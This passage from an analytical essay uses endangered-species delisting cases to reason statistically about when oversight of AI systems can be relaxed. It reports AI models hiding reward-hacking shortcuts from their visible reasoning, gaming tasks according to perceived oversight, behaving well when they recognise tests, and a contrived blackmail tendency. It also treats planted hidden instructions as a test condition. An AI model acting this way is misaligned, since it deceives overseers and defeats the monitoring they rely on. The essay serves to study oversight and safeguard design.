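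Akçakaya and colleagues also warn that even a species in the safest category may rely on conservation. Until 2022 assessors could mark such a species as "near threatened", but IUCN ended the practice because species at every level of risk can depend on conservation. A separate scheme, the Green Status of Species, now measures that dependence. An AI developer would likewise need separate measures of how often a system misbehaves and how far its good behaviour depends on the safeguards around it.

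### The flying squirrel

The West Virginia northern flying squirrel is a small nocturnal animal that glides between trees in the Appalachian mountains. When the Fish and Wildlife Service listed it in 1985, scientists had documented ten living squirrels. By 2006 they had caught 1,063 at 107 sites. These are totals of animals caught, which depend on how many traps people set and for how long. The increase alone is not enough to establish how much the population grew, and nobody had estimated its size at either date.

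The squirrel's 1990 recovery plan called for populations that were stable or growing in at least 80 percent of its designated recovery areas. When the Service delisted the squirrel in 2008, it relied instead on what it called persistence, meaning that people kept catching squirrels at known sites over several generations. Scientists and conservation groups objected that a species could persist in this sense while its numbers fell. The Service answered that the data were "not indicative of a declining population".

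Simple arithmetic supports the objectors. Suppose a survey has a one in ten chance of catching any particular squirrel at a site. If *N* squirrels live there, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9^*N*, which is almost 100 percent for 100 squirrels, 98.5 percent for 40 and 88 percent for 20. The site could fall from 100 squirrels to 40, a loss of 60 percent, and surveyors would still nearly always record the species as present. The one in ten chance is invented, but any measure that records only presence or absence will respond slowly to a decline until few animals are left.

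A local group, Friends of Blackwater, sued, and a district court struck down the delisting in 2011. The government won on appeal, by two votes to one, in the D.C. Circuit's *Friends of Blackwater v. Salazar* (2012). The majority accepted that the criteria in a recovery plan do not bind the Service, a reading the Service later used for the wood stork. "A plan is a statement of intention, not a contract," the majority wrote. It compared a plan to a map that helps a traveller, and the five factors to the sign at the end of the road. The majority was deferring to the agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that kind of deference in 2024, though it left earlier rulings in place.

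On persistence, the majority reasoned that the Act requires the Service to use the best data available but not to collect more. A proper population estimate would have needed many thousands of nest boxes and traps. Widespread persistence also makes extinction less likely, so the persistence data were at least relevant.

Judge Rogers, dissenting, argued that persistence shows only that a species has survived, whereas the Act requires recovery. The Service had also admitted that its proposal inaccurately referred to an increase in the number of squirrels. Rogers also objected that the Service had set out its revised criteria in a document written after the public comment period had closed, so the decision to delist seemed to be determining the criteria instead of the reverse.

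The delisting may still have been correct. The Service had found that the forests were regenerating and that none of the five factors still threatened the squirrel, which was better evidence than the trapping records. But the majority's view of the recovery plan as a map has a drawback if the agency following the plan also decides when the species has recovered. Officials need some freedom to abandon an outdated criterion, as they did with good reason for the wood stork. Their decisions would be more credible if they published the new measure and invited criticism of it before applying it.

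### When the count improves and the conduct does not

Measuring an AI system can change how it behaves. The squirrel survey was insensitive, but it did not have this problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and developers often read a model's reasoning to check for them.

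Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If the 26 percent is a fair guide to the increase in shortcuts, every 100 at the start had become about 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones fell from about 89 to about 80. Although the model was taking more shortcuts, a reviewer who counted the mentioned ones would have recorded a small improvement, and one who counted suspicious words would have recorded a large one.

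This was one small run, separate from any production model, and Google inferred the shortcuts indirectly. But in a similar run, after the reasoning was hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa cited the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same principle should apply to recovery criteria for AI, because once developers train a model to score well on a measure, that measure is much weaker evidence that the model deserves less oversight.

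Some models may be able to control their visible reasoning even without such training. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at this, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the relevant test did not yet exist.

### Why a system behaves well

In this analogy, an AI system's behaviour record corresponds to a population count, and an account of why the system behaves well corresponds to a threat analysis. Both can be made fairly concrete.

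For the coding assistant that might be cleared to edit files in test projects without asking, a count criterion that met Himes Boor's standards could require fewer than one unauthorised change per 10,000 edits over 90 days of work on those projects. Reviewers would estimate the rate with 95 percent confidence from a stated number of randomly sampled logs, and someone would have to explain why one in 10,000 was low enough. A threat criterion would deal with the causes of unauthorised changes. The developer might have to show that training had not rewarded such changes, and that instructions hidden in a file by an outsider would not lead the assistant to make them.

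A good record alone would not be enough, because two systems can have the same record for different reasons. *Why Do Models Task Game?* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploited flaws in its tasks depended on what it believed about oversight and about its grader's ability. Removing supervision from such a model would also remove one of the reasons for its good record, much as delisting a species can bring back hunting.

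An account of causes is not enough either, because it may be wrong. Much of a model's character comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train it on example answers, often written by another model called the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) report that the obvious way to remove a bad trait, deleting the examples that display it, often works surprisingly poorly. They studied traits of Gemini that included confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher answer them removed both traits, but dropping the prompts did not. They do not yet know which features of the examples pass on the traits.

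A developer who deleted the bad examples and declared the threat gone without testing the model would be making the mistake that the vermilion darter's plan invites, which is to check the water and not the fish. Even experts can be wrong about which stage of training a trait comes from. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related traits seemed to come from its initial training and supervised fine-tuning. The researchers had not expected this, and they cautioned that it might not apply to other models or to later versions of Gemini.

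Threat analysis for AI may improve. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. With such measurements, a developer could show that a pressure towards misconduct had weakened, as a biologist can show that a pollutant has declined. Someone would still have to check that the finished model misbehaved less.

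### How strict to be

Doak and colleagues leave the choice of acceptable risk to society. A short calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a safeguard is still needed, *C* the saving from lifting it if it is not, and *L* the net loss from lifting it if it is. On average, lifting the safeguard gains (1 − *p*)*C* and costs *pL*. The gain is larger only when

*p* < *C* / (*C* + *L*).

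If lifting a safeguard wrongly would do as much harm as lifting it rightly would do good, the operator can lift it whenever it is more likely than not to be unnecessary. If the harm would be 99 times the good, the probability that the safeguard is still needed must be below 1 in 100. The rule requires certainty only if the possible loss is unlimited. Akçakaya and colleagues make a similar point about the Red List, where criteria strict enough to catch every species at risk might also include many that are in almost no danger.

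The calculation also shows why a clean record may be weak evidence. Suppose an operator starts with a 20 percent probability that the safeguard is still needed, or odds of 1 to 4. Lowering that to 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, requires evidence about 25 times less likely to come from a system that still needs the safeguard than from one that does not. Suppose also that a safe system would always produce a clean record, and that an unsafe one would do so 90 percent of the time because it behaves well when watched. A clean record then lowers *p* only from 20 percent to about 18 percent. More months of the same record may add almost nothing, since a system that recognised the monitoring in January will probably recognise it in December.

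Two kinds of evidence can together lower *p* enough even when neither does so alone. A behaviour record gathered in a way the system could not detect might be five times less likely to come from an unsafe system than from a safe one. Alone, that record would lower *p* from 20 percent to just under 5 percent, which is still too high. An equally strong analysis of the system's training would do the same. If the two are independent, their combined factor of 25 would lower *p* to just below 1 percent. But if the analysts drew their conclusions from the same behaviour record, the operator would be counting much of the evidence twice.

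The operator can also lower *L*. Suppose the loss of 99*C* assumes a mistake that continues for a year, with harm building up evenly. If monitoring exposes the mistake and the operator restores the safeguard within a month, the loss falls to about 8*C*, and the operator can accept a *p* of nearly 11 percent. If the monitoring costs a fifth of what lifting the safeguard saves, the limit on *p* is still close to 9 percent. The month must include the response lag, the time between deciding to restore protection and the protection taking effect.

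Quick reversal helps much less when the harm comes all at once. If 49*C* of the loss is immediate and irreversible, catching the mistake within a month lowers the total only to about 53*C*, and *p* must stay below 2 percent. An assistant that spoils files with good backups does gradual, repairable harm, but one that publishes a customer's passwords does immediate harm that nobody can undo. This is a reason to set separate criteria for each safeguard, based on the worst thing it prevents.

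These figures are illustrative, and in practice people will disagree about all three quantities. They will probably disagree most about *L*, because the operator may not bear all of it. If two thirds of the loss fell on outsiders and the operator ignored that share, it would use a loss of 33*C* and lift the safeguard at a *p* of almost 3 percent, although the limit would be 1 percent if it counted the whole loss.

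## How long to watch, and how much evidence is enough

The piping plover must meet its recovery criteria for five years, and the invented criterion for the coding assistant ran for 90 days. Each period is long enough only if observers would probably have noticed by the end that the species was still in trouble or the system still misbehaved. Biologists have checked how long a record they needed for the gray whale, which has been delisted.

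### The gray whale

The eastern North Pacific gray whale feeds in the Arctic in summer and migrates along the west coast of North America to lagoons in Mexico. Commercial whalers brought it close to extinction. Since 1967, observers on the California coast have counted the whales as they swim south, though not every winter. In June 1994 the US government took the population off the endangered list, judging that it had recovered.

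Gerber, DeMaster and Kareiva (1999), in *Gray whales and the value of monitoring data*, worked out how much of this record the decision had needed. Their method had four steps:

1. Take 19 years of counts and pick out every run of consecutive counts of a given length. Nineteen counts contain 15 runs of five, for example, and nine runs of eleven.
2. For each run, estimate the population's average growth rate and the margin of error around it, assuming steady average growth with random variation from year to year.
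3. Apply the same rule to each run to decide whether the whale belongs on the list.
4. Compare the answers, and find the length at which they consistently favour delisting.

Eleven years of data clearly supported delisting, but with fewer than ten, the decision was "precariously uncertain". A short record is unreliable because one unusual winter can dominate the estimated growth rate. In a model of this kind, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the time covered, so halving it requires four times as many years of data.

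The necessary data had cost the National Marine Fisheries Service about $660,000, which Gerber and colleagues considered surprisingly modest because delisting could eventually save much more. However, *Saving the Whales* (Gallessich, 2000) quotes a warning from an article led by Gerber that adequate monitoring programmes "will not be inexpensive and will not be brief".

All the runs came from one population that was in fact growing, and many overlapped, so they cannot show how often a decade of growth comes before a collapse. Because of the missed winters, eleven years of data may have taken more than eleven calendar years to collect.

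### The whale since 1994

*Abundance of Eastern North Pacific Gray Whales 2025/2026* (Lang, Eguchi and Weller, 2026) gives the newest estimate as 17,750 whales, with a 95 percent range of 15,930 to 20,530. The table shows some earlier estimates from the same report.

| Winter | Estimated whales | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1967/68 | 13,426 | First count in the series |
| 1987/88 | 26,916 | Latest estimate available when officials proposed delisting in 1991 |
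| 1993/94 | 20,103 | Last count before delisting |
| 1997/98 | 21,135 | Last count before the five-year review |
| 2000/01 | 16,369 | After the die-off of 1999–2000 |
| 2015/16 | 27,270 | Highest estimate so far |
| 2022/23 | 14,590 | Towards the end of the die-off of 2019–2023 |
| 2023/24 | 19,600 | Apparent recovery |
| 2024/25 | 12,890 | Lowest since the early 1970s |
| 2025/26 | 17,750 | Newest estimate |

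In the five winters after the delisting, the Fisheries Service made only two full counts of the whales, in 1995/96 and 1997/98. It held a workshop in March 1999 to review the evidence. Rugh, Muto and colleagues (1999), in *Status Review of the Eastern North Pacific Stock of Gray Whales*, reported a population of about 26,600, growth of 2.5 percent a year and no evidence of an imminent threat. The workshop participants recommended keeping the whale off the list and monitoring it for five more years.

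A die-off began that same year, and the review already contained some signs of it. The preliminary estimate of calves migrating north was 471, down from 1,316 in 1998. By mid-June there had been 114 strandings in Mexico, more than twice as many as in any earlier year on record, although people had also searched harder. Older research had found a 30 percent drop in the production of amphipods, the small crustaceans that the whales eat. If monitoring had stopped at the legal minimum of five years, it would have ended just as the die-off was beginning.

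The figures available in 1999 showed that the population had grown by a quarter since 1987/88. In 2012, Laake and colleagues published a re-analysis of the old surveys. Their revised estimates, which the table uses, show that the population shrank by about a fifth over the same ten years. Both sets of estimates show long-term growth since 1967, but anyone relying on the most recent trend would have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

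The newest estimate is also hard to believe as it stands, because it is 38 percent above the previous winter's and a gray whale population can probably grow by only about 6 percent a year. Even if the population had been at the top of the previous winter's range and grown at that rate, it would not have reached the bottom of the new range. Lang and colleagues conclude that something other than births and deaths must be affecting the estimates, perhaps a change in migration or in the share of whales that observers see. Their correction for missed whales still relies on paired counts from two winters around 2010.

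Food probably explains much of the longer pattern. *Boom-Bust Cycles in Gray Whales Associated with Dynamic and Changing Arctic Conditions* (Stewart, Joyce and colleagues, 2023) found that major die-offs happened when prey was scarce and ice cover was high, and that each one cut the population by 15 to 25 percent. The latest decline has been longer and deeper. The IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group's *Emerging Concern for Gray Whales in the Eastern North Pacific* reports 690 stranded gray whales between December 2018 and November 2023. NOAA Fisheries' *West Coast Gray Whale Estimate Shows Increase, New Count Determines* (2026) reports that the 2025 estimate of 85 calves was the lowest on record and that strandings have risen again.

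This does not prove the delisting was a mistake. The newest estimate is still above the one for 1967/68, and Lang and colleagues note that earlier rises and falls fit a recovered population whose food supply varies. Tims (2026) reported in *Scientists gathering in Newport say gray whales won’t go extinct* that researchers who met in Oregon in September did not expect the whale to go extinct, though they saw the decline as a warning.

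In the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Launched to Protect Imperiled Gray Whales* (2026), three groups announced that they intended to sue the Fisheries Service for missing a deadline on their petition to put the gray whale back on the list. They said the population had fallen by as much as half in a decade. The 2024/25 estimate was 53 percent below the peak, but the newest estimate is 35 percent below it.

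In 1994 officials could establish that the population had grown for decades, but they could not have predicted from any number of past counts how much food a warmer Arctic would provide 25 years later. Stewart now thinks that such an Arctic may not be able to support 25,000 gray whales, the University of Maryland Center for Environmental Science reported. A long record can show that a species has done well under the conditions during that period, but officials who delist it are also assuming that those conditions will last.

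### The chance of noticing a decline

Statistical power is the probability that a survey will detect a real change. Scientists often aim for 80 percent, which means missing one real decline in five. Power is higher when the record is longer or the decline is steeper, and lower when numbers vary a lot from year to year.

*Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends* (White, 2019) resampled the records of 822 vertebrate populations, mostly birds, as Gerber and colleagues had resampled the whale counts. Detecting a trend with 80 percent power took 15.9 years of data on average. Seventy-two percent of the populations needed at least ten years, and 31 percent needed at least twenty. Lifespan made no significant difference after allowing for the strength of the trend and the variability of the counts, although White had expected long-lived species to need longer records.

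Whales are especially hard to monitor. *Lessons from Monitoring Trends in Abundance of Marine Mammals* (Taylor and Martinez, 2007) estimated how often scientists would fail to detect a population falling by half in 15 years. With the survey effort of the time, they would have missed 72 percent of such declines in large whales, but only 5 percent in seals and similar animals that they could count on land.

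Infrequent counts are one reason population trends are hard to detect. A common recommendation is to make three estimates over at least ten years. White, Schakner and colleagues found in *Detecting population trends for US marine mammals* that this was seldom enough even for three well-studied populations of killer whales, belugas and humpbacks, and they recommended seven or more estimates. Gray whales were counted only twice in their first five years off the list. Participants in the 1999 workshop could also draw on decades of earlier counts, but the two new ones gave them little evidence of whether delisting had changed anything.

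A declining species keeps losing animals while scientists wait for more data. In one calculation from *Population ecology and the management of whale watching operations*, a dolphin population shrinks by 1.8 percent a year. Scientists would need 12 years of annual surveys to detect this decline with 80 percent power, and about a fifth of the dolphins would be gone by then. A report that finds no significant decline is therefore reassuring only if it also states how large a decline the survey could have missed.

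### Periods that end with an event

American officials can choose a monitoring period longer than five years. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service's *Post-Delisting Monitoring Plan Guidance Under the Endangered Species Act* (2008), the right length depends on the age at which the species breeds, the remaining threats and how quickly those threats could take effect. The wood stork's ten-year period is one result. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2018) also proposed 12 years for the black-capped vireo, a songbird found in Texas and Oklahoma.

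The guidance also describes an imaginary darter, a small fish whose survival is heavily affected by periodic droughts. After delisting, officials would monitor it for 20 years or until the end of one drought of a stated severity, whichever came later. The fish would already have had to keep up its numbers through a drought before delisting, so the later drought would be a second test.

A date alone would not be enough, because a severe drought might not occur before it. If each year has a 1 in 15 chance of a severe drought, there is a 71 percent chance of having none in five years and about a 25 percent chance of having none in 20. Surveyors might therefore collect two decades of excellent data without learning whether the fish could survive a severe drought, the threat most likely to kill it.

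The gray whale would have passed a test of this kind. Monitoring through one spell of scarce prey and heavy ice would have covered the die-off of 1999–2000, after which the population grew to its highest estimate. Passing would not have helped predict the decline after 2019, because surviving one bad spell is weak evidence of how a population will fare in a longer or worse one.

Monitoring periods that depend on an event can also last a very long time. Under the guidance, officials should monitor only as long as needed to verify that removing protection did no serious harm, since the money could help species in greater danger. When the guidance first appeared, Congress had set aside no special funds for monitoring delisted species. The National Marine Fisheries Service's 2018 revision, *Post-Delisting Monitoring Plan Guidance*, keeps the original statement of purpose word for word. The agency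 renewed the revision in April 2026 and scheduled its next review for May 2031.

An AI system's equivalent of a drought would be any condition that makes misconduct more likely. For the coding assistant, such conditions include a file with hidden instructions from an outsider, a test it cannot pass honestly and a password left where it can find it. Clearance could require good conduct for at least 90 days and through at least 1,000 encounters with such conditions. Biologists have to wait for a drought, whereas AI developers can stage most of these conditions, although the system may recognise that they are staged.

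### Counting tasks instead of days

Exposure is a better measure of evidence about an AI system than calendar time, because a system might do ten tasks in a month or ten million. Exposure means the number and variety of tasks in which the system could have failed. An assistant that never has access to a password provides no evidence about whether it would leak one, however long it works.

For the simplest case, suppose that a system fails in a share *r* of its tasks and that the tasks are independent of one another. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *r*)^*n*. To find the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

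*n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes *n* tasks without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95 percent confidence means that a system with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean the system is 95 percent likely to be safe, which would also depend on how likely that seemed beforehand.

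To show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, an operator therefore needs about 300,000 clean tasks. If the monitor catches a share *d* of failures, the limit becomes 3/(*dn*), so with a monitor that catches half of them, the operator needs about 600,000 clean tasks. At one minute per task, reviewing them all would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one full-time reviewer.

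A system with one recorded failure can still qualify, but it needs a longer record. The 3 becomes about 4.7, so even with a perfect monitor the operator needs roughly 470,000 tasks in total, including the one that failed. Discarding the failure and restarting the count until a clean run of 300,000 appeared would be wrong, because such a run can happen by luck. If 20 systems each failed once per 100,000 tasks on average, about one of them would complete 300,000 tasks without a failure.

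The limit also has to suit the scale of use. A system that does a million tasks a day and fails once in 100,000 tasks fails about ten times a day. That might be acceptable if each failure is a misplaced comment in a test file, but not if each one deletes a customer database.

Engineers have used this kind of reasoning for decades to show the limits of testing. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses aircraft software that was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours of operation, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

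Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a long clean record is a weak basis for predicting another. Suppose that an operator at first considers every failure rate equally likely. After *n* clean tasks, the chance that the next *m* will all be clean is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

After *n* clean tasks, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is about one half if *m* equals *n*. After 300,000 clean tasks, the chance of another 30 million is about 1 percent. An operator with independent reasons to expect a low failure rate could be more optimistic, but the record alone would not justify that optimism.

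Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the argument to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went into general use.

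Software tasks take much less time to complete than road miles, so an AI operator can often collect 300,000 of them, but it is harder to ensure that they provide as much evidence as 300,000 independent trials.

### Why clean tasks may count for less

Tasks from the same project tend to go well or badly together. Suppose the 300,000 tasks come from 3,000 projects with 100 tasks each. A common rough correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of tasks per project and *ρ* measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the 300,000 tasks count as about 27,500 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,200. Running the same 1,000 test tasks 300 times each could be even worse, because the system would have faced only 1,000 different situations.

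A system with a low overall failure rate can still fail much more often under rare conditions. Suppose only 300 of the 300,000 clean tasks involved a file with hidden instructions. For such files, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/300, or 1 percent, on the failure rate. A system that failed in 1 percent of these cases and nowhere else would have an overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000. But if attackers learned of the weakness and planted hidden instructions in a tenth of all files, the overall rate would rise to 1 in 1,000. Operators should therefore set a minimum exposure for each dangerous condition as well as for all tasks combined.

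Reviewers can introduce a similar error when they choose which tasks to check. The 2008 federal guidance gives the example of surveyors who save time by checking only the birds of prey nests within three miles of a road. They would probably overestimate the damage from human disturbance and might miss thefts of chicks from remote nests. Reviewers who checked only short, readable logs might likewise miss misconduct during a long, complicated task.

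The monitor's catch rate is uncertain too. Reviewers can estimate it by planting known failures and counting how many the monitor finds. If it finds 50 out of 100, the true rate could easily be as low as 40 percent, so a cautious reviewer would require 750,000 clean tasks instead of 600,000. The estimated rate applies only to failures like the planted ones, and it can go out of date, as the whale counters' correction may have done.

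Evaluation awareness can reduce the evidence further. If the system recognised 90 percent of the tasks as tests, only the other 30,000 show how it behaves when it does not think it is being tested. The limit is then 1 in 10,000 at best. Usually nobody knows what share the system recognised. The count also applies only to the version that did the tasks.

With all these corrections, even a very large number of clean tasks may support only a modest claim. The rule of three is still useful, because an operator who works through the corrections has to state how many tasks there were, how varied they were and how many failures the monitor would have missed. A report of "six months without an incident" leaves out all of this information.

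Evaluators can learn more from the same number of tests by measuring how close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test request would produce a particular harmful response, even if the model had not yet given one. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular pattern as the sample grew, and they extended that pattern to predict what would happen with many more requests. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry.

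Biologists do something similar when they use photographs to measure how fat gray whales are, since thin whales can reveal a food shortage before many die. But the forecasting method assumes that the test requests resemble those in real use. It can predict how often unusually provocative requests of a familiar kind will arrive, but not what the model will do when users start making kinds of requests that nobody sampled.

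## Testing whether good behaviour depends on the safeguards

An operator with a record of 300,000 clean tasks has usually collected them with the safeguards running, so they provide no direct evidence of what would happen without the safeguards. Counts of a protected species have the same limitation. For one songbird, biologists obtained much of the missing evidence through a withdrawal trial, in which they removed protection from a small part of the range, measured what happened and then removed more.

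### Species that recover only with help

In *Conservation-Reliant Species*, Goble, Wiens and colleagues (2012) call a species conservation-reliant when people can manage the threats to it but cannot eliminate them. Some of these species need population management, which means acting directly on the animals, for example by releasing captive-bred ones. Others need threat management, such as controlling a predator or parasite year after year.

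Scott, Goble and colleagues (2010) classed 84 percent of the species listed under the Endangered Species Act as conservation-reliant, meaning that they expect these species to need long-term management. Goble and colleagues give the same figure for listed species that have recovery plans. The figure is a forecast, and for most of these species probably nobody has tested it by stopping the management. If the forecast is right, requiring species to survive unaided before delisting would keep most of them on the list permanently. Goble and colleagues would allow delisting if there are sufficient assurances that the management will continue.

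Such assurances can fail for financial reasons. Fuller Lab's *A good problem to have* describes a 2025 study of the saiga antelope, the giant panda, the red-crowned crane and the black-faced spoonbill. Many grant programmes give priority to species in the Red List's threatened categories, so a species that moves to a safer category may no longer qualify for the money that supports its recovery. This warning is based on four well-known Asian species and includes no measured rate at which funding falls. The study still supports accurate downlisting, with long-term funding arranged in advance. Similarly, the team that maintains a monitor at an AI company may find its budget harder to defend once managers have declared the system trustworthy.

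### Closing the cowbird traps

Kirtland's warbler is a small songbird that nests almost entirely in young jack pine forest in northern Michigan. The brown-headed cowbird lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and the hosts raise the cowbird chicks at the expense of their own. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Removing the Kirtland's Warbler From the Federal List* (2019), cowbirds parasitised between 48 and 86 percent of the warbler nests observed from 1903 to 1971, and the warblers raised less than one chick per nest.

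Managers began intensive trapping in 1972. Parasitism fell, averaging 3.4 percent over the next ten years, and the warblers raised about 2.8 chicks per nest. Observers counted 2,383 singing males by 2015, up from 167 in 1987. Newly planted forest also contributed to the increase.

These figures did not show whether the warbler still needed the traps. Parasitism might have been low because the traps were working, or because few cowbirds remained in the area. The traps had caught about 3,600 cowbirds a year on average, but recent catches were below 1,500, which suggested that there were fewer cowbirds to catch.

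Cooper, Rushing and Marra (2019) tested this in *Reducing the conservation reliance of the endangered Kirtland's warbler through adaptive management*. They closed some of the traps, searched for warbler nests, and used each year's results to decide how many traps to close the following year.

| Breeding season | Traps closed, out of 55 | Nests checked | Nests parasitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12 | 157 | 1 |
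| 2016 | 12 | 128 | 2 |
| 2017 | 18 | 100 | 0 |
| 2018 | All in the main breeding range | 129 | 1 |

In the first three seasons, cowbirds parasitised 3 of 385 nests. The Service took this as evidence that each trap protected a much larger area than the one-mile radius planners had assumed. If that was the whole explanation, the warbler still needed traps, but fewer of them. However, parasitism would also have been this low if there were hardly any cowbirds left to trap. Closing all the traps in 2018 helped to separate the two explanations, because no nearby trap was then protecting the nests.

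The sample of 129 nests, one of them parasitised, was large enough for the purpose. By the method used earlier for a system with one recorded failure, the true rate of parasitism was below about 3.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. Even if every parasitised nest lost all its chicks, the loss of chicks would also be at most about 3.6 percent. In simulations that the Service cites, losing 5 percent of chicks every year for 50 years made almost no difference to the population's growth rate. The 3.6 percent limit is somewhat optimistic because the nests came from only eight field sites and neighbouring nests probably share the same cowbirds.

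Several features made the trial informative:

- The biologists measured the harm that the traps prevented. Parasitism shows up within a season, whereas a fall in the number of adult warblers might take years to become clear.
- They searched for nests in the same way whether or not the traps were open. Trap catches could not have served as the measure, because a closed trap catches nothing.
- Decades of records from before 1972 showed what failure would look like. If parasitism had returned to even half its old level, dozens of nests would have been affected in 2018.
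- A bad result would have done limited damage. The population was well above its recovery goal of 1,000 pairs, and managers could have reopened the traps before the next season.

The trial could not show how long the result would last. A female cowbird can lay up to 40 eggs in a season, so their numbers might build up again. In *Terrestrial Native Species and Habitat Restoration*, USGS, the US government's geological and biological research agency, says that nobody understands why cowbirds declined in the region and concludes that continued management will be necessary. The Service wrote only that trapping could be reduced "at least temporarily". The warbler has since declined, but Margenau, Cooper and colleagues found in *Spatially structured brown-headed cowbird control measures* that parasitism stayed low after the trapping stopped. They suggest resuming it if cowbirds increase.

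The trial also tested only one of the warbler's supports. Fires used to renew the jack pine forest about every 60 years, but firefighting has lengthened the interval to as much as 775 years, so foresters cut and replant the trees. In 2015, this work supplied more than 85 percent of the breeding habitat in use in the northern Lower Peninsula of Michigan. Researchers have begun testing cheaper ways of planting (Cooper, Haradon and colleagues, 2024, *Preliminary evaluation of habitat use, pairing rate, and reproductive success*), but nobody proposes to stop planting altogether. The warbler can apparently do without the traps for now, but it remains conservation-reliant.

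### Why the result did not hold in Texas

Cowbirds also parasitise black-capped vireos, which have a large population at Fort Hood, a military base in Texas. Before managers began controlling cowbirds there in 1988, more than 90 percent of vireo nests were parasitised. From 1997 to 2005, the rate was about 4 percent on the east side of the base and 5 percent on the west. Someone who saw only the later figures might have expected Fort Hood to do as well without trapping as Michigan later did.

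In 2006 researchers stopped cowbird control on the west side and continued it on the east. Parasitism on the west side rose from 7.9 percent in the first year to 23.1 percent by the third, while on the east side it never exceeded 4.4 percent. The Service says the vireos' nest survival on the west side fell to an unsustainable level. Predators also took more nests there, so cowbirds probably did not cause the whole difference.

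Unlike Michigan in 2018, this trial had a comparison group, the east side, which was under the old protection in the same year. Without it, the researchers could not have ruled out a bad year for vireos across the base. Parasitism also rose slowly enough that a short trial might have missed it. After one season, the rate on the west side was only two or three percentage points above its earlier average, which a manager might have taken for ordinary variation.

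The two places differed in how many cowbirds could return once trapping stopped. In Michigan, observers found only 67 cowbirds in 1,134 counts at warbler nesting areas where traps were closed. Earlier researchers had found few cowbirds by North American standards, even far from the traps. Cowbirds were a much greater threat in central Texas. In its 2018 rule delisting the vireo, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reported that cowbirds had been declining in Texas too, but that the vireo still needed cowbird control in the eastern part of its range, perhaps "perpetually". Cowbirds were less of a problem in the drier west.

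The Michigan result would not have held everywhere, even for the same species. A few Kirtland's warblers nest in Wisconsin, where cowbirds parasitised 10 to 66 percent of nests, depending on the year, even with trapping. Conservation Evidence's *Removing brown-headed cowbirds Molothrus ater temporarily reduces parasitism on Bell's vireos* reports that removing cowbirds in Kansas helped only briefly, and that the remaining cowbirds produced more young.

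A low parasitism rate under trapping was therefore a poor guide to what would happen without it, and the number of cowbirds in the surrounding country was a better one. For an AI system, the corresponding measure would be how often it meets the pressures and temptations that a safeguard is meant to counter. An assistant that needs no approval step in a company's private test projects, where outsiders cannot plant instructions, might need one once it works on public code.

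### A withdrawal trial for an approval step

Suppose the operator of the coding assistant wants to know whether people still need to approve its edits. The approval step, like the cowbird traps, provides some evidence while it is still in place. If approvers refuse 20 unauthorised changes in 100,000 edits and miss one, only one takes effect. Without the approvers, 21 would take effect, assuming the assistant attempted the same changes. An operator who counted only the changes that took effect would underestimate the number to expect without approval by a factor of 21.

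The calculation assumes that the assistant attempts the same things whether or not it needs approval. If it attempts fewer unauthorised changes because someone will look at them, the true figure without approval is higher than 21. Only a trial can measure this second kind of dependence. The operator could waive approval for a random share of edits, require it for the rest, and compare how often the assistant attempts an unauthorised change in each group. The same monitor would have to check both groups, because otherwise the approvers would find extra misconduct in their own group and make the unapproved edits look better than they were.

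The trial would need far more edits than the biologists needed nests. Let *p*₁ be the rate of misconduct with the safeguard and *p*₂ the rate without it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each group needs roughly

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

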